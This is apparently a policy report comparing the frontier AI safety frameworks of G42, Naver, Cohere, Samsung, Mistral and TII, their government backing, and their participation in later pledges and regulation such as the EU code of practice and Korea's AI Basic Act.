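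Only the order of events supports this reading. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, talked about getting a data centre built in Canada so that people could do their work in the country. The programme's web page, the Government of Canada's *AI Compute Challenge*, mentions a commitment to safe and responsible AI, but only as general background. Cohere was also the obvious candidate, since no other Canadian company was selling large language models on a comparable scale.

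Cohere had already made a safety promise directly to the Canadian government. It was among the first to sign Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, launched in September 2023. A second promise, made to Britain and South Korea, would have done little more to please Ottawa.

The C$240 million went towards a C$725 million project, according to the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. Canada's strategy for sovereign computing power began with this project, a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that the American cloud company CoreWeave built and operates. Cohere is the data centre's main tenant.

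Further support followed under Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025. Cohere agreed that June to work with the government on AI research and safety, and in August it signed a memorandum on using its technology in the public service. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* notes that the memorandum is not binding. According to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said at an industry conference that year that the government would make Cohere "a Canadian champion". The phrase matches the national champion explanation, but she used it more than a year after the Seoul commitments.

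On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in return for shares, probably the largest such commitment Canada has ever made to a technology company. It will pay in stages and check the company's progress against a list of obligations. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) gives them as follows:

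- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in the country by the same year
- Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships, with openings for students and recent graduates
- further cooperation with Canada's AI Safety Institute on building and using advanced AI safely

The last item is the closest any of the three governments has come to making safety a condition of support. Unlike the jobs and infrastructure items, it has no number or date, so Cohere could satisfy it with a few joint projects. The list does not mention the Seoul commitments, risk thresholds or a published framework. Still, the item shows that a government can write safety into a funding agreement, which makes the lack of a comparable item in the French and Korean announcements look more like a choice.

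Cohere is also becoming partly European through a merger with Aleph Alpha, announced in April 2026. Aleph Alpha had been Mistral's ally in the fight over the AI Act and had since stopped building frontier models. Hemmadi (2026) reported that the Canadian and German governments backed the deal and that Cohere said it would remain Canadian-owned. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and was Aleph Alpha's main investor, is putting in €500 million and will supply computing power from its own cloud. According to Marchandon, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, the companies signed the final agreement on 16 September, which gives the merged company headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, but they still needed regulators' approval.

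*Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) reported that Carney made his announcement on the first day of a Canada-EU summit, where he was seeking an alliance of middle powers that would depend less on the United States. Nvidia is investing in the same round. By then Cohere was a national champion with a government shareholder, but in May 2024 its public backing was only an unallocated line in a budget.

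## The safety frameworks the six firms did and did not publish

France, South Korea and Canada seem to have backed their AI companies without asking for a safety framework. The frameworks are still useful evidence of why the firms signed, because each firm decided how much work to put into its own. Each firm was due to publish its thresholds, a commitment to halt and some account of outside scrutiny by the Paris summit in February 2025.

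G42, Naver and Cohere published frameworks, and Samsung published a document about on-device AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, includes Mistral and TII among the signatories that have published nothing. Naver has two rows in the table because it issued a new version of its framework in July 2026.

| Firm | Document and date | Thresholds | Commitment to halt | Outside scrutiny |
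|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, 6 February 2025 | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Deployment and development | Annual outside audits |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, 17 June 2024 | None, only a timetable for evaluations | Deployment only | Work with universities, no audit |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework 2.0, 7 July 2026 | None | None stated | Advice from independent experts |
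| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, early 2025 | None | None | Outside security testing and red-teaming |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | Left out of METR's comparison | Left out of METR's comparison | Left out of METR's comparison |
| Mistral | None on METR's list | – | – | – |
| TII | None on METR's list | – | – | – |

Twenty companies have signed the commitments, including four that joined before the Paris summit. METR credits twelve with a safety framework, lists six without one, and covers the other two, IBM and Samsung, in a separate note. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the six firms covered here and none of the three Chinese signatories.

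### How outsiders compared the frameworks

METR, which proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, also publishes the simplest comparison of them. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks on nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting, a timetable for evaluations, and testing meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. G42's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 framework has five and Cohere's has four. METR counts an element as present whether the firm gave it a sentence or three pages, so the count is a better guide to what is missing than to the quality of the rest.

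Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks in more depth in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each one, giving less credit for "may consider" than for a firm promise. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

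| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Naver (2024) | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

No company scored well, partly because the scale describes what a mature industry would do. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on every criterion would still score only 54 per cent, so the companies' ranking is more informative than their distance from 100. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, so a firm that promises much and does little can outscore a firm with careful engineers and a short document.

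G42 came third, which is remarkable for a company that had no frontier model when it signed. SaferAI and METR both helped G42 write its framework, and SaferAI also devised the scale it then used to grade the result. G42 probably scored well because it took advice from people who knew what a good framework should contain by their own standard. There is no need to suspect favouritism, since Stelling and colleagues disclose these connections and give the quotations and reasons behind all 780 of their scores.

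### G42's thresholds

G42 set thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and offensive cybersecurity. METR quotes the biological threshold, which a model reaches if it could either help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice, or help design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage.

The first part is close to OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which also concerns help for people with basic training. Testers could check for it by giving beginners a related but harmless laboratory task with and without the model and comparing the results. G42 gave no figure for how large the difference would have to be, so someone at the company would still have to decide.

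The cyber threshold is much looser. METR's extract describes a model whose capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", while G42's website summary refers to enabling automated cyberattacks. If G42 applied the first wording literally, it would cover almost any model that writes decent code, and an outsider could not tell from it when G42 would have to act.

The company's press release also includes "autonomous decision-making risks" among the risks with thresholds, but its website summary lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible future additions.

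G42 promises stricter safeguards as a model becomes riskier, with four levels for deployment and four for protecting model weights from theft. At the second deployment level, G42 filters prompts and monitors use in real time. At the third, it releases the model in stages and has testers attack it. A model at the first security level poses no significant security risk and might be released as open source. By the third, G42 encrypts the weights, requires more than one person to approve access and uses a "zero-trust" network, which checks every request, even those from inside the company.

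Stelling and colleagues found that G42's framework clearly describes the deployment safeguards for the first three levels but not for the fourth, which applies to the most dangerous models. They also found nothing in it about how G42 would contain a model that acted against its developers' wishes.

### What G42's security promises suggest

If G42 signed to reassure Washington, its framework should be unusually strong on security, and in one respect it is. Stelling and colleagues rated G42's security goals at 90 per cent, higher than any other firm's, against 75 for Google DeepMind and Meta. One goal is to make it "highly unlikely" that state-sponsored groups, organised criminals or terrorists could obtain a model's weights.

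Some details weaken the case that G42 wrote its framework for an American audience. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include some protection for weights, so G42's doing so is not evidence of this. When Stelling and colleagues looked at the measures G42 would take rather than its goals, its score fell to 34 per cent, behind Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. G42's summary also leaves out chips, customer checks and export controls, which licensing officials cared about most. A company that wanted to use its framework in a licence application had good reason to mention them. G42 may have thought that the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with Microsoft already covered them.

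The American explanation therefore accounts for the security promises only moderately well. A sincere concern about misuse accounts for them about equally well, and G42 would also have made them if it had simply followed its advisers.

### G42's governance board and audits

G42 scored higher on governance than on any other group of criteria. It set up a Frontier AI Governance Board, and Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a full risk committee of this kind at management level. According to G42's press release, Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board, and the other members are the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI.

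All four are G42 executives. Jackson is also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that developed the Jais models, so the head of the safety board also runs a business whose models the board might have to stop. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 no credit for oversight by its board of directors.

G42 tried to make up for this with audits and regular reporting. It promised annual external audits of whether it follows the framework, internal audits, and channels for employees to report problems. Its evaluation teams are to report to the governance board at least every six months, and the company is to publish a transparency report every year. G42 scored highest of the twelve companies for outside audits, at 90 per cent. Anthropic came next with 75 per cent, and its reviewers check whether it followed its procedures but do not judge the outcome.

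G42 went furthest beyond what the pledge asks by promising outside audits. Research on voluntary programmes suggests that these audits are the part most likely to change behaviour, so a firm that wanted only a good reputation would be tempted to leave them out. But a firm can promise an audit without spending anything until the audit begins. Much of the framework was still a plan when G42 published it. The company gave itself six months to set up governance, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities, and another six to extend its safeguards.

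METR lists G42 among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Stelling and colleagues gave G42's promise to pause only 25 per cent, half what Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received. In the press release, G42 said only that if a model approached a threshold it would add safeguards, modify a system's behaviour or "limit deployment", which are weaker measures than the halt the Seoul text requires.

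### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver published its framework much sooner than G42, and it was much shorter. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two kinds of risk, "loss of control" and "misuse", and handles each differently.

To address the risk of losing control of AI, Naver sorted AI systems by how advanced they are and set a timetable for evaluating them. Hyperscale AI, the lowest category, has no regular evaluation. Frontier AI, the most capable that exists or will exist in the next few years, is due for evaluation every three months, or sooner if its performance increases sixfold. Naver will set a timetable for future AI once its capabilities are clearer.

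Naver can use training compute as a stand-in for performance. If it evaluated a frontier model in January and by February had trained a successor with six times as much compute, it would evaluate the successor at once instead of waiting until April. Performance does not rise in proportion to compute, so in practice this trigger for evaluation would reflect the size of the training run more than what the model can do. It is still precise by the standards of the field, and Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 per cent for evaluation frequency, second only to Anthropic.

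However, Naver did not say what an evaluator should look for, or what result would be alarming. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework, although the pledge requires them. Naver also described itself as the third in the world to build a "hyperscale" language model centred on its own language. If HyperCLOVA X belonged in that category, Naver's only product of the relevant kind was exempt from the three-month rule. Naver may not have intended this exemption, because it wrote elsewhere in the framework that large language models should have periodic reviews.

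For misuse, Naver used a matrix with two questions. One is whether a system is for general or special purposes, with biochemical weapons as the example of a special use. The other is how much it needs safety guardrails. The answers give four outcomes:

- General purpose, low need: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards.
- General purpose, high need: withhold it until Naver has taken additional safety measures.
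- Special purpose, low need: open it only to authorised users.
- Special purpose, high need: do not deploy it.

The last outcome is the closest Naver came to the pledge's promise to halt, but it applies only to deployment, while the Seoul text also covers development. Naver could go on training such a model and keep it in-house. Naver wrote that such cases might exist "in theory", so it does not seem to have expected any.

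Naver also did not describe any test for the two risks it had named. The datasets it said it used on HyperCLOVA X measure social bias and responses to sensitive questions in Korean. A month before the Seoul summit, Naver had held a red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to make language models produce disinformation, discriminatory answers, illegal content and help with cyberattacks, among other things. So Naver was testing for harm before anyone asked it to sign, as one would expect of a concerned company, though the harms were mostly everyday ones.

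Naver was the only one of the twelve companies to leave out the protection of model weights, which it would hardly have done if it had been writing for American officials. The last part of its framework is about developing "safe sovereign AI" with other countries, which was also Naver's sales pitch.

The copy on Naver's corporate site must be a reissue, because its cover lists the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026, as the document's manager. The web version of 7 August 2024 (NAVER, 2024) has the same timetable and matrix, so the reissue did not change the main rules.

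### What changed in Naver's 2026 version

On 7 July 2026, Naver replaced this text, which it now calls "Beta", with NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). The new framework focuses on services, such as Naver's shopping agent and AI search summaries. Naver gave three reasons for the change: the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another, Naver now combines its own models with other companies', and South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, came into effect in January 2026.

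Naver now classifies risks by who might be hurt and how. The possible victims are users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem", and the possible harms are to life and physical safety, to economic value, and through unjust discrimination. Loss of control, the other category from 2024, is not among the nine combinations. Naver explained that it had built on the 2024 misuse risks, but it gave no reason for leaving out loss of control, although the pledge asks for one.

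The matrix has also changed, and the two versions are easy to misread side by side because both use the word "special".

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "special" | Dangerous purposes, such as biochemical weapons | Areas where services use "High-Impact AI" as the AI Basic Act defines it |
| Second question | How much the system needs guardrails | How strongly the service affects people and protected values |
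| Special, high | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Special, low | Authorised users only | Set up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General, high | Withhold until more safety measures are in place | Set up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General, low | Deploy and monitor | Set up safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |

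In the 2026 version, Naver also considers whether people use a general service broadly or narrowly, because its impact may grow as it spreads. A general service used for many purposes goes into the "general, high" row.

A tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first shows the difference. In 2024 Naver would probably have classed it as general purpose with a high need for guardrails, and held it back until the guardrails were ready. The AI Basic Act treats health care as a high-impact area, so the tool now falls in the strictest cell and needs an impact assessment before launch. Naver has arguably become more careful about this kind of product, and banning every hospital tool would make no sense.

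If a general chatbot proved good at explaining how to make a nerve agent, Naver would have had to restrict that ability or not deploy the system under the 2024 matrix. In 2026 a chatbot counts as a general service with a broad scope, so Naver must set up safety measures suited to the context. Its evaluators might still decide that the chatbot failed the company's safety standards. But Naver no longer states anywhere that some systems must not be released, and the strictest treatment now applies to regulated services instead of weapons.

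METR would probably no longer credit Naver with two of its five elements under the new version: the conditions for halting deployment and the fixed timetable for evaluations.

The change can be defended. Naver is mainly a service company, and most of the harm it could do would come through its products. In the same month it said it was basing HyperCLOVA X on Nvidia's open models, and Nvidia has its own framework for the underlying model. Internal oversight has also improved, because a dedicated team, the AI Safety Center, now advises the service teams. A board committee still makes the final decisions.

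The defence is weaker for the sovereign cybersecurity models that the Naver-led consortium is to build, because an attack tool for specialists has little in common with a shopping agent. "Life and physical safety" and "economic value" are broad enough to include damage from a cyberattack, but the framework provides no method for deciding when such a model would be too dangerous to build. Naver did acknowledge in the framework's closing pages that AI agents now act on their own within limits set by users, and promised to examine new risks as they arise.

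The revision makes fear of catastrophe a less convincing motive for Naver's signature. In 2024 the company wrote that it took the risk of AI disempowering humanity seriously. A company that believed this would hardly have dropped the subject without explanation two years later, when models were far more capable. Naver may have meant it at the time and changed its mind, or it may have borrowed the summit's vocabulary. The 2026 framework fits the national champion explanation better, because Naver organised it partly around a Korean law and named South Korea's AI Safety Institute and telecommunications standards association as partners, though any Korean company would have to take account of that law. Neither version mentions the Seoul commitments.

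### Cohere's argument about which risks matter

Cohere published its framework in early 2025, and on most points it is the least like what the pledge describes. METR found neither thresholds nor conditions for halting in it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on the promise to pause if safeguards prove inadequate, and only Cohere received a zero.

Cohere did have a clear method for deciding which risks to work on. It considers what its models can do, then grades the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm from low to very high. Stelling and colleagues gave this method 75 per cent, the highest score of any company for setting priorities. METR lists two resulting groups of risks. One is malicious use, such as writing malware or sexually exploiting children. The other is harmful outputs, such as computer code with security holes or results that discriminate illegally. A typical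 case of harmful output would be a Cohere model that helps a bank assess loan applications and treats one ethnic group worse.

Cohere wrote that it had considered more extreme dangers and excluded them. It argued that studies of whether such capabilities would arise and cause real harm were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lacked a clear theory of how the harm would happen. Stelling and colleagues list the excluded risks in one place as radiological and nuclear weapons and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously. Elsewhere they add chemical and biological weapons.

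Cohere had a point about autonomous replication in early 2025, when the evidence was mostly experimental and hard to interpret, but its argument was already weak for biological weapons, if it meant to include them. METR reports that OpenAI had found that one of its models could help experts plan known biological threats, and that another, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Anthropic had run trials comparing beginners with and without access to its model. Cohere's own models may have been well short of this, but in that case it could have said so and set a threshold for when they caught up.

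The more basic objection is that firms need thresholds most for harms that have not happened yet. A firm that waits for solid evidence that an AI can help make a weapon will set its threshold only after an AI already can. Stelling and colleagues also point out that Cohere did not explain what would change its position.

According to METR, Nvidia also put specific harms in particular uses ahead of catastrophe, as Cohere did. Cohere's position matched what Aidan Gomez had said when the company signed. A firm that had signed only out of politeness would more likely have copied the standard list of catastrophic risks, which would have attracted less criticism.

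The framework is therefore some evidence that Cohere wanted to influence what people mean by AI safety, but it is equally good evidence of commercial interest, because the risks it lists are those that corporate customers ask about. The governance arrangements suggest that Cohere put little effort into the rest. Its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, and it brings in outsiders for security tests and red-teaming. Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing on board committees, audits or whistleblowing.

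### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung published what METR calls an on-device AI safety framework. On-device models run on a phone or other product, not on a company's servers, and the device's limited memory and battery keep them far smaller than the models the pledge covers. METR does not count Samsung among the twelve companies with frameworks for severe risks.

Some of the pledge's requirements hardly make sense for models that run on phones. Samsung has already sold millions of phones with the model weights on them, so guarding the weights against theft would achieve little. Cutting off access to a dangerous model is also much harder on phones than on a server. It would make more sense to keep dangerous abilities out of these models, and small models are unlikely to have them anyway. For the large models behind some Galaxy features, Samsung relied on Google, which has its own framework.

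Samsung's document is about devices, so it leaves out any larger model the company runs on servers, including for its own employees. Samsung may have had no server model near the frontier, but it could have said so in a paragraph. The focus on devices is consistent with Samsung signing because its government was hosting the summit, then writing about the business it was in. It doesn't fit the American explanation well, since Samsung had the engineers and lawyers to write a full framework if it had thought anyone in Washington cared.

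### Nothing from Mistral or TII

Stelling and colleagues, like METR, name Mistral and TII among the six signatories that had not published frameworks despite promising to. The other four are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and Zhipu.

Neither firm had to write a framework from scratch. METR has drafted example documents that anyone can adapt, including one for "pre-frontier" AI, and offers to help developers write their own. TII could also have followed G42, in the same city, whose framework allows open release of models that pose no significant security risk. TII's models would almost certainly have qualified. By publishing one page explaining this, TII would have kept most of its promise and could still have released the Falcon models.

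TII's failure to publish a framework is informative because the task was small. If TII had signed to make Abu Dhabi look reliable in Washington, someone in the emirate should have noticed that it missed the deadline, especially as the other Emirati signatory, G42, met it with a good deal of publicity. More likely, TII accepted an invitation and nobody there was responsible for following up. Abu Dhabi may also have thought one good framework was enough.

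Mistral is harder to excuse, because it was the only one of the six with a model near the frontier when it signed. Cohere and Magic, an American start-up, both published frameworks, though young companies like Mistral do miss deadlines for lack of staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave Mistral an F in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Mistral's score of 0.33 was the lowest of the nine companies graded.

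That index covers much more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six areas in the edition they examined, so a company that says little in public will score badly even if its engineers are careful. Mistral's result suggests that publishing on safety was a low priority for a company that by then had large investors and several government customers, but it does not show that the company's models are dangerous.

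Mistral may have written a safety framework that it has not published. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to give a framework to regulators, who can read it without the public seeing it. An unpublished framework would serve the law's purpose, but it would not let outsiders know what the company had promised, as the pledge was meant to do. It would also fit with Mensch's doubts about extreme risks, since someone who thinks thresholds for catastrophe are a distraction would write them down only when a regulator required it.

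Mistral did not publish a framework, which is weak evidence against the idea that it signed the pledge to shape the common rules. A framework would have been an obvious way to show other governments how it thought thresholds should work, but the company had other ways to influence the law.

### Whether a framework changed a release

Naver did not mention a delayed or withheld model in either of its frameworks, nor did G42 in its announcement. The closest Naver came in its 2024 text was to cite "AI safety updates" to HyperCLOVA X as an example of a technical safeguard. Companies rarely advertise products they have held back, so these omissions are weak evidence that the frameworks had no effect.

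G42's biological threshold was the point at which a model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. When G42 published its framework, the best models were only approaching that point and G42's own were well behind them, so the threshold could not have stopped a release in 2025, however sincerely the company meant it. It may still matter, because weaker developers tend to reach the same capabilities as the leaders some time later. Cohere and Naver set no capability thresholds, so no test result would have obliged either to stop.

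G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard together with its framework. It is an open platform that scores AI models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, although G42 has no threshold for chemistry. Inception built the tests. The pledge did not require anything like this, and running such tests costs more than writing about them. The leaderboard is the best evidence that some people at G42 cared about AI safety, and it also let the company publish a ranking under its own name.

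## The firms' part in later pledges and rule-making

A firm that signed in Seoul to gain a voice in the rules had many chances to use it afterwards. Between the Paris summit of February 2025 and late 2026, governments and industry bodies launched several new codes, pledges and reporting schemes, most of which publish their participants' names. The explanation that firms signed to gain a voice is therefore easier to check than the others, at least as to whether they took part. The table shows which of these lists name each of the six firms. "Unconfirmed" means that the public lists do not establish whether a firm took part.

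| Instrument or forum | G42 | TII | Naver | Samsung | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework due at the Paris summit, February 2025 | Published | None | Published in 2024 | On-device models only | None | Published |
| G7 Hiroshima reports, to November 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, October 2026 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, September 2026 | No | No | No | No | Signed | Signed |
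| New Delhi company commitments, February 2026 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Work with safety institutes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | In the Korean institute's consortium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Cooperation promised in 2026 funding deal |
| UN work | Unconfirmed | Sponsor of the AI for Good summit | Presentation in Geneva, 2024 | Sponsor of the AI for Good summit | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

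Apart from Cohere, the six took little part in what followed.

### Companies tend to sign at home

The Hiroshima scheme was the easiest to join. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then designed a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the scheme opened officially at the Paris summit. Companies describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them.

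Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen companies that promised to report when the scheme opened, and none of the six is among them. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published a report from only one of the six, Cohere, on 2 October. Neither difficulty nor South Korea's absence from the G7 can explain why the others stayed out, since a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, has filed twice.

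Five of the six firms did not join this initiative, although it required very little of them and the theory of symbolic adoption predicts that firms will join such initiatives for their reputation. The host country seems to be a better predictor of which firms join. Seven of the thirteen companies in the first Hiroshima group were Japanese, and Japan led the G7 when it began the process. Samsung and Naver, both South Korean, signed in Seoul. In New Delhi, four of the eleven signatories were Indian. Firms seem to join when their own government is the host, which supports the explanation that they signed because the hosts asked. This explanation works less well for G42, TII and Mistral, none of which is South Korean.

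The New Delhi commitments came out of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, lists Cohere alongside six American companies and the four Indian developers. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the companies’ two promises, which are to publish anonymised findings on how people use their AI and to test their systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out loss of control and national security, which attendees had discussed urgently in the corridors.

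Naver's absence is slightly surprising, because testing AI in more languages and cultures is close to what its founder had called for in Seoul. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote at the summit, arguing that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", but he does not seem to have signed. Digital Watch Observatory's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) includes a transcript in which the Indian minister calls twelve leaders to the stage by first name, and Arthur is not one of the names. G42 used the summit to announce a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras and two research institutions.

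Some policymakers told Nolan that the Paris summit had begun to shift the series from governance to commerce. A firm that joined in May 2024 hoping to help write shared risk thresholds would have found the hosts losing interest in them within a year. Its decision not to attend in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that it never wanted a say in the rules.

### Cohere's long list of signatures

Cohere had signed the White House commitments and Canada's voluntary code before Seoul. It has since added the New Delhi commitments, the Hiroshima report and two EU codes. The second code, from 2026, is about marking AI-generated content, and the European Commission lists both Cohere and Mistral as signatories.

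Cohere's Hiroshima report may be a result of the New Delhi promise, because The Asia Group expected signatories to report progress through that scheme. The report's release four weeks before Ottawa announced its investment in the company is weak evidence that the two are connected, because the OECD published about thirty reports that day.

Cohere signs pledges so often that it is probably not weighing each one for the influence it offers. It sells to banks, governments and other cautious organisations, which like suppliers to have such pledges on file. Signing also required little of it. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models covers only the most advanced ones, and as with the Seoul commitments, Cohere's models were probably too small to trigger the rules.

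Cohere does take positions of its own, though, and in July 2026 it joined American technology companies in a public appeal for open-source AI, as BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reported. It had already released its most powerful language model, Command A+, for anyone to download. Although Cohere's main product is aimed at businesses, co-founder Nick Frosst said that open release helps put its models in consumers' hands. Cohere's support for open-source AI is the kind of opinion about the rules that the voice explanation predicts. It also fits poorly with the Seoul promise, since Cohere's safety framework has no threshold above which it would keep a model's weights private.

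### The club the six did not join

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement, and the forum does not appear to have announced another member since.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Forum has an entry requirement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must:

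- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for handling them
- have a review process that can delay or suspend a release
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders
- help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years

Mistral probably had frontier models in 2024 but has published no guidelines. Naver and G42 had guidelines but no frontier model. Samsung puts Google's Gemini on its phones, so it could perhaps have argued that it deploys frontier models at scale, but it would first have had to write about severe risks.

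The Forum matters for the voice explanation because it has done some of the detailed work that governments left undone after Seoul. In March 2025 it announced an agreement on sharing information, and a month later it began a series of technical reports on how to write the frontier safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories had promised. The Forum was an obvious place for any of the six firms in this report that wanted to shape what a good framework contains, but its only members were six American companies. Non-members could still comment from outside. The Forum may have turned some of them away, but membership applications are not public.

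### What the EU code means for Mistral

Of the six firms, only Mistral has signed a demanding set of rules that probably applies to its own models, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Developers must obey the AI Act either way, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, with less paperwork. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies signed in the first round, including Mistral. Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, refused and argued that the code restricts innovation.

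Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every developer of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The developer of a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

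From there the signatory's duties resemble the Seoul commitments, with more detail and an official reader. The company writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and gives its reasons for choosing them. It must consider at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the system
- cyberattacks
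- harmful manipulation of people

The firm then tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or else hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It also sends the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and notifies the office of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

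Under the Seoul text, if Mistral's testers found that a new model gave a novice real help with a nerve agent, the company would compare the result with a threshold it had chosen and decide what to tell the public. Under the code it would still choose the threshold, but officials could ask why it was so high. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

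Whether Mistral has these duties now depends on the model. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large and its July 2024 successor were each trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both came out before the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that the Commission can enforce the rules for existing models only from 2027. It could enforce them for newer models from 2026. That earlier date would apply to Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, if its training compute was high enough.

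The code is less strict for companies that release their models openly. A signatory need not protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model, or once it has published the weights itself. Mistral can benefit from both provisions because it is behind the frontier and publishes many of its models.

Mensch has called American executives' warnings of extreme risk a distraction, yet Mistral has agreed to analyse loss of control for any model in the top group. He may have signed the code because proving compliance another way would have cost more. The code also covers AI's power to influence people, a danger he does take seriously.

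### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, according to the OECD. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, with provisions for research, data infrastructure and business clusters, but it also creates three kinds of duty for companies.

Transparency is the duty that applies most often to Naver and Samsung. A company must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI and must mark the product's output, with a clear notice if the output could be mistaken for a real person or event. For example, when a Galaxy phone fills in a missing part of a photograph, Samsung must make sure the user knows AI did it. Naver has the same duty for its chatbots and AI search summaries.

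The second group of duties covers "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care, hiring, loan decisions, energy and public services. Providers must manage the risks, explain the main reasons behind a result as far as is technically possible, allow human supervision and keep records. Naver would have all of these duties if it sold a bank a tool for judging loan applications. Most of Samsung's AI features are for photographs, translation and notes and would fall outside the list, but some health functions may be covered.

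Only the third duty resembles the Seoul commitments. It requires developers of very large systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for accidents and report to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, among other criteria. That is ten times the EU's threshold and more than twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o. No Naver or Samsung model is known to come near it.

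| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Frontier models, with no numerical test | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further criteria |
| Who sees the risk assessment | The public, with exceptions | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The science ministry |
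| Promise to halt | Development and deployment | No release unless the risk is acceptable | None stated |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

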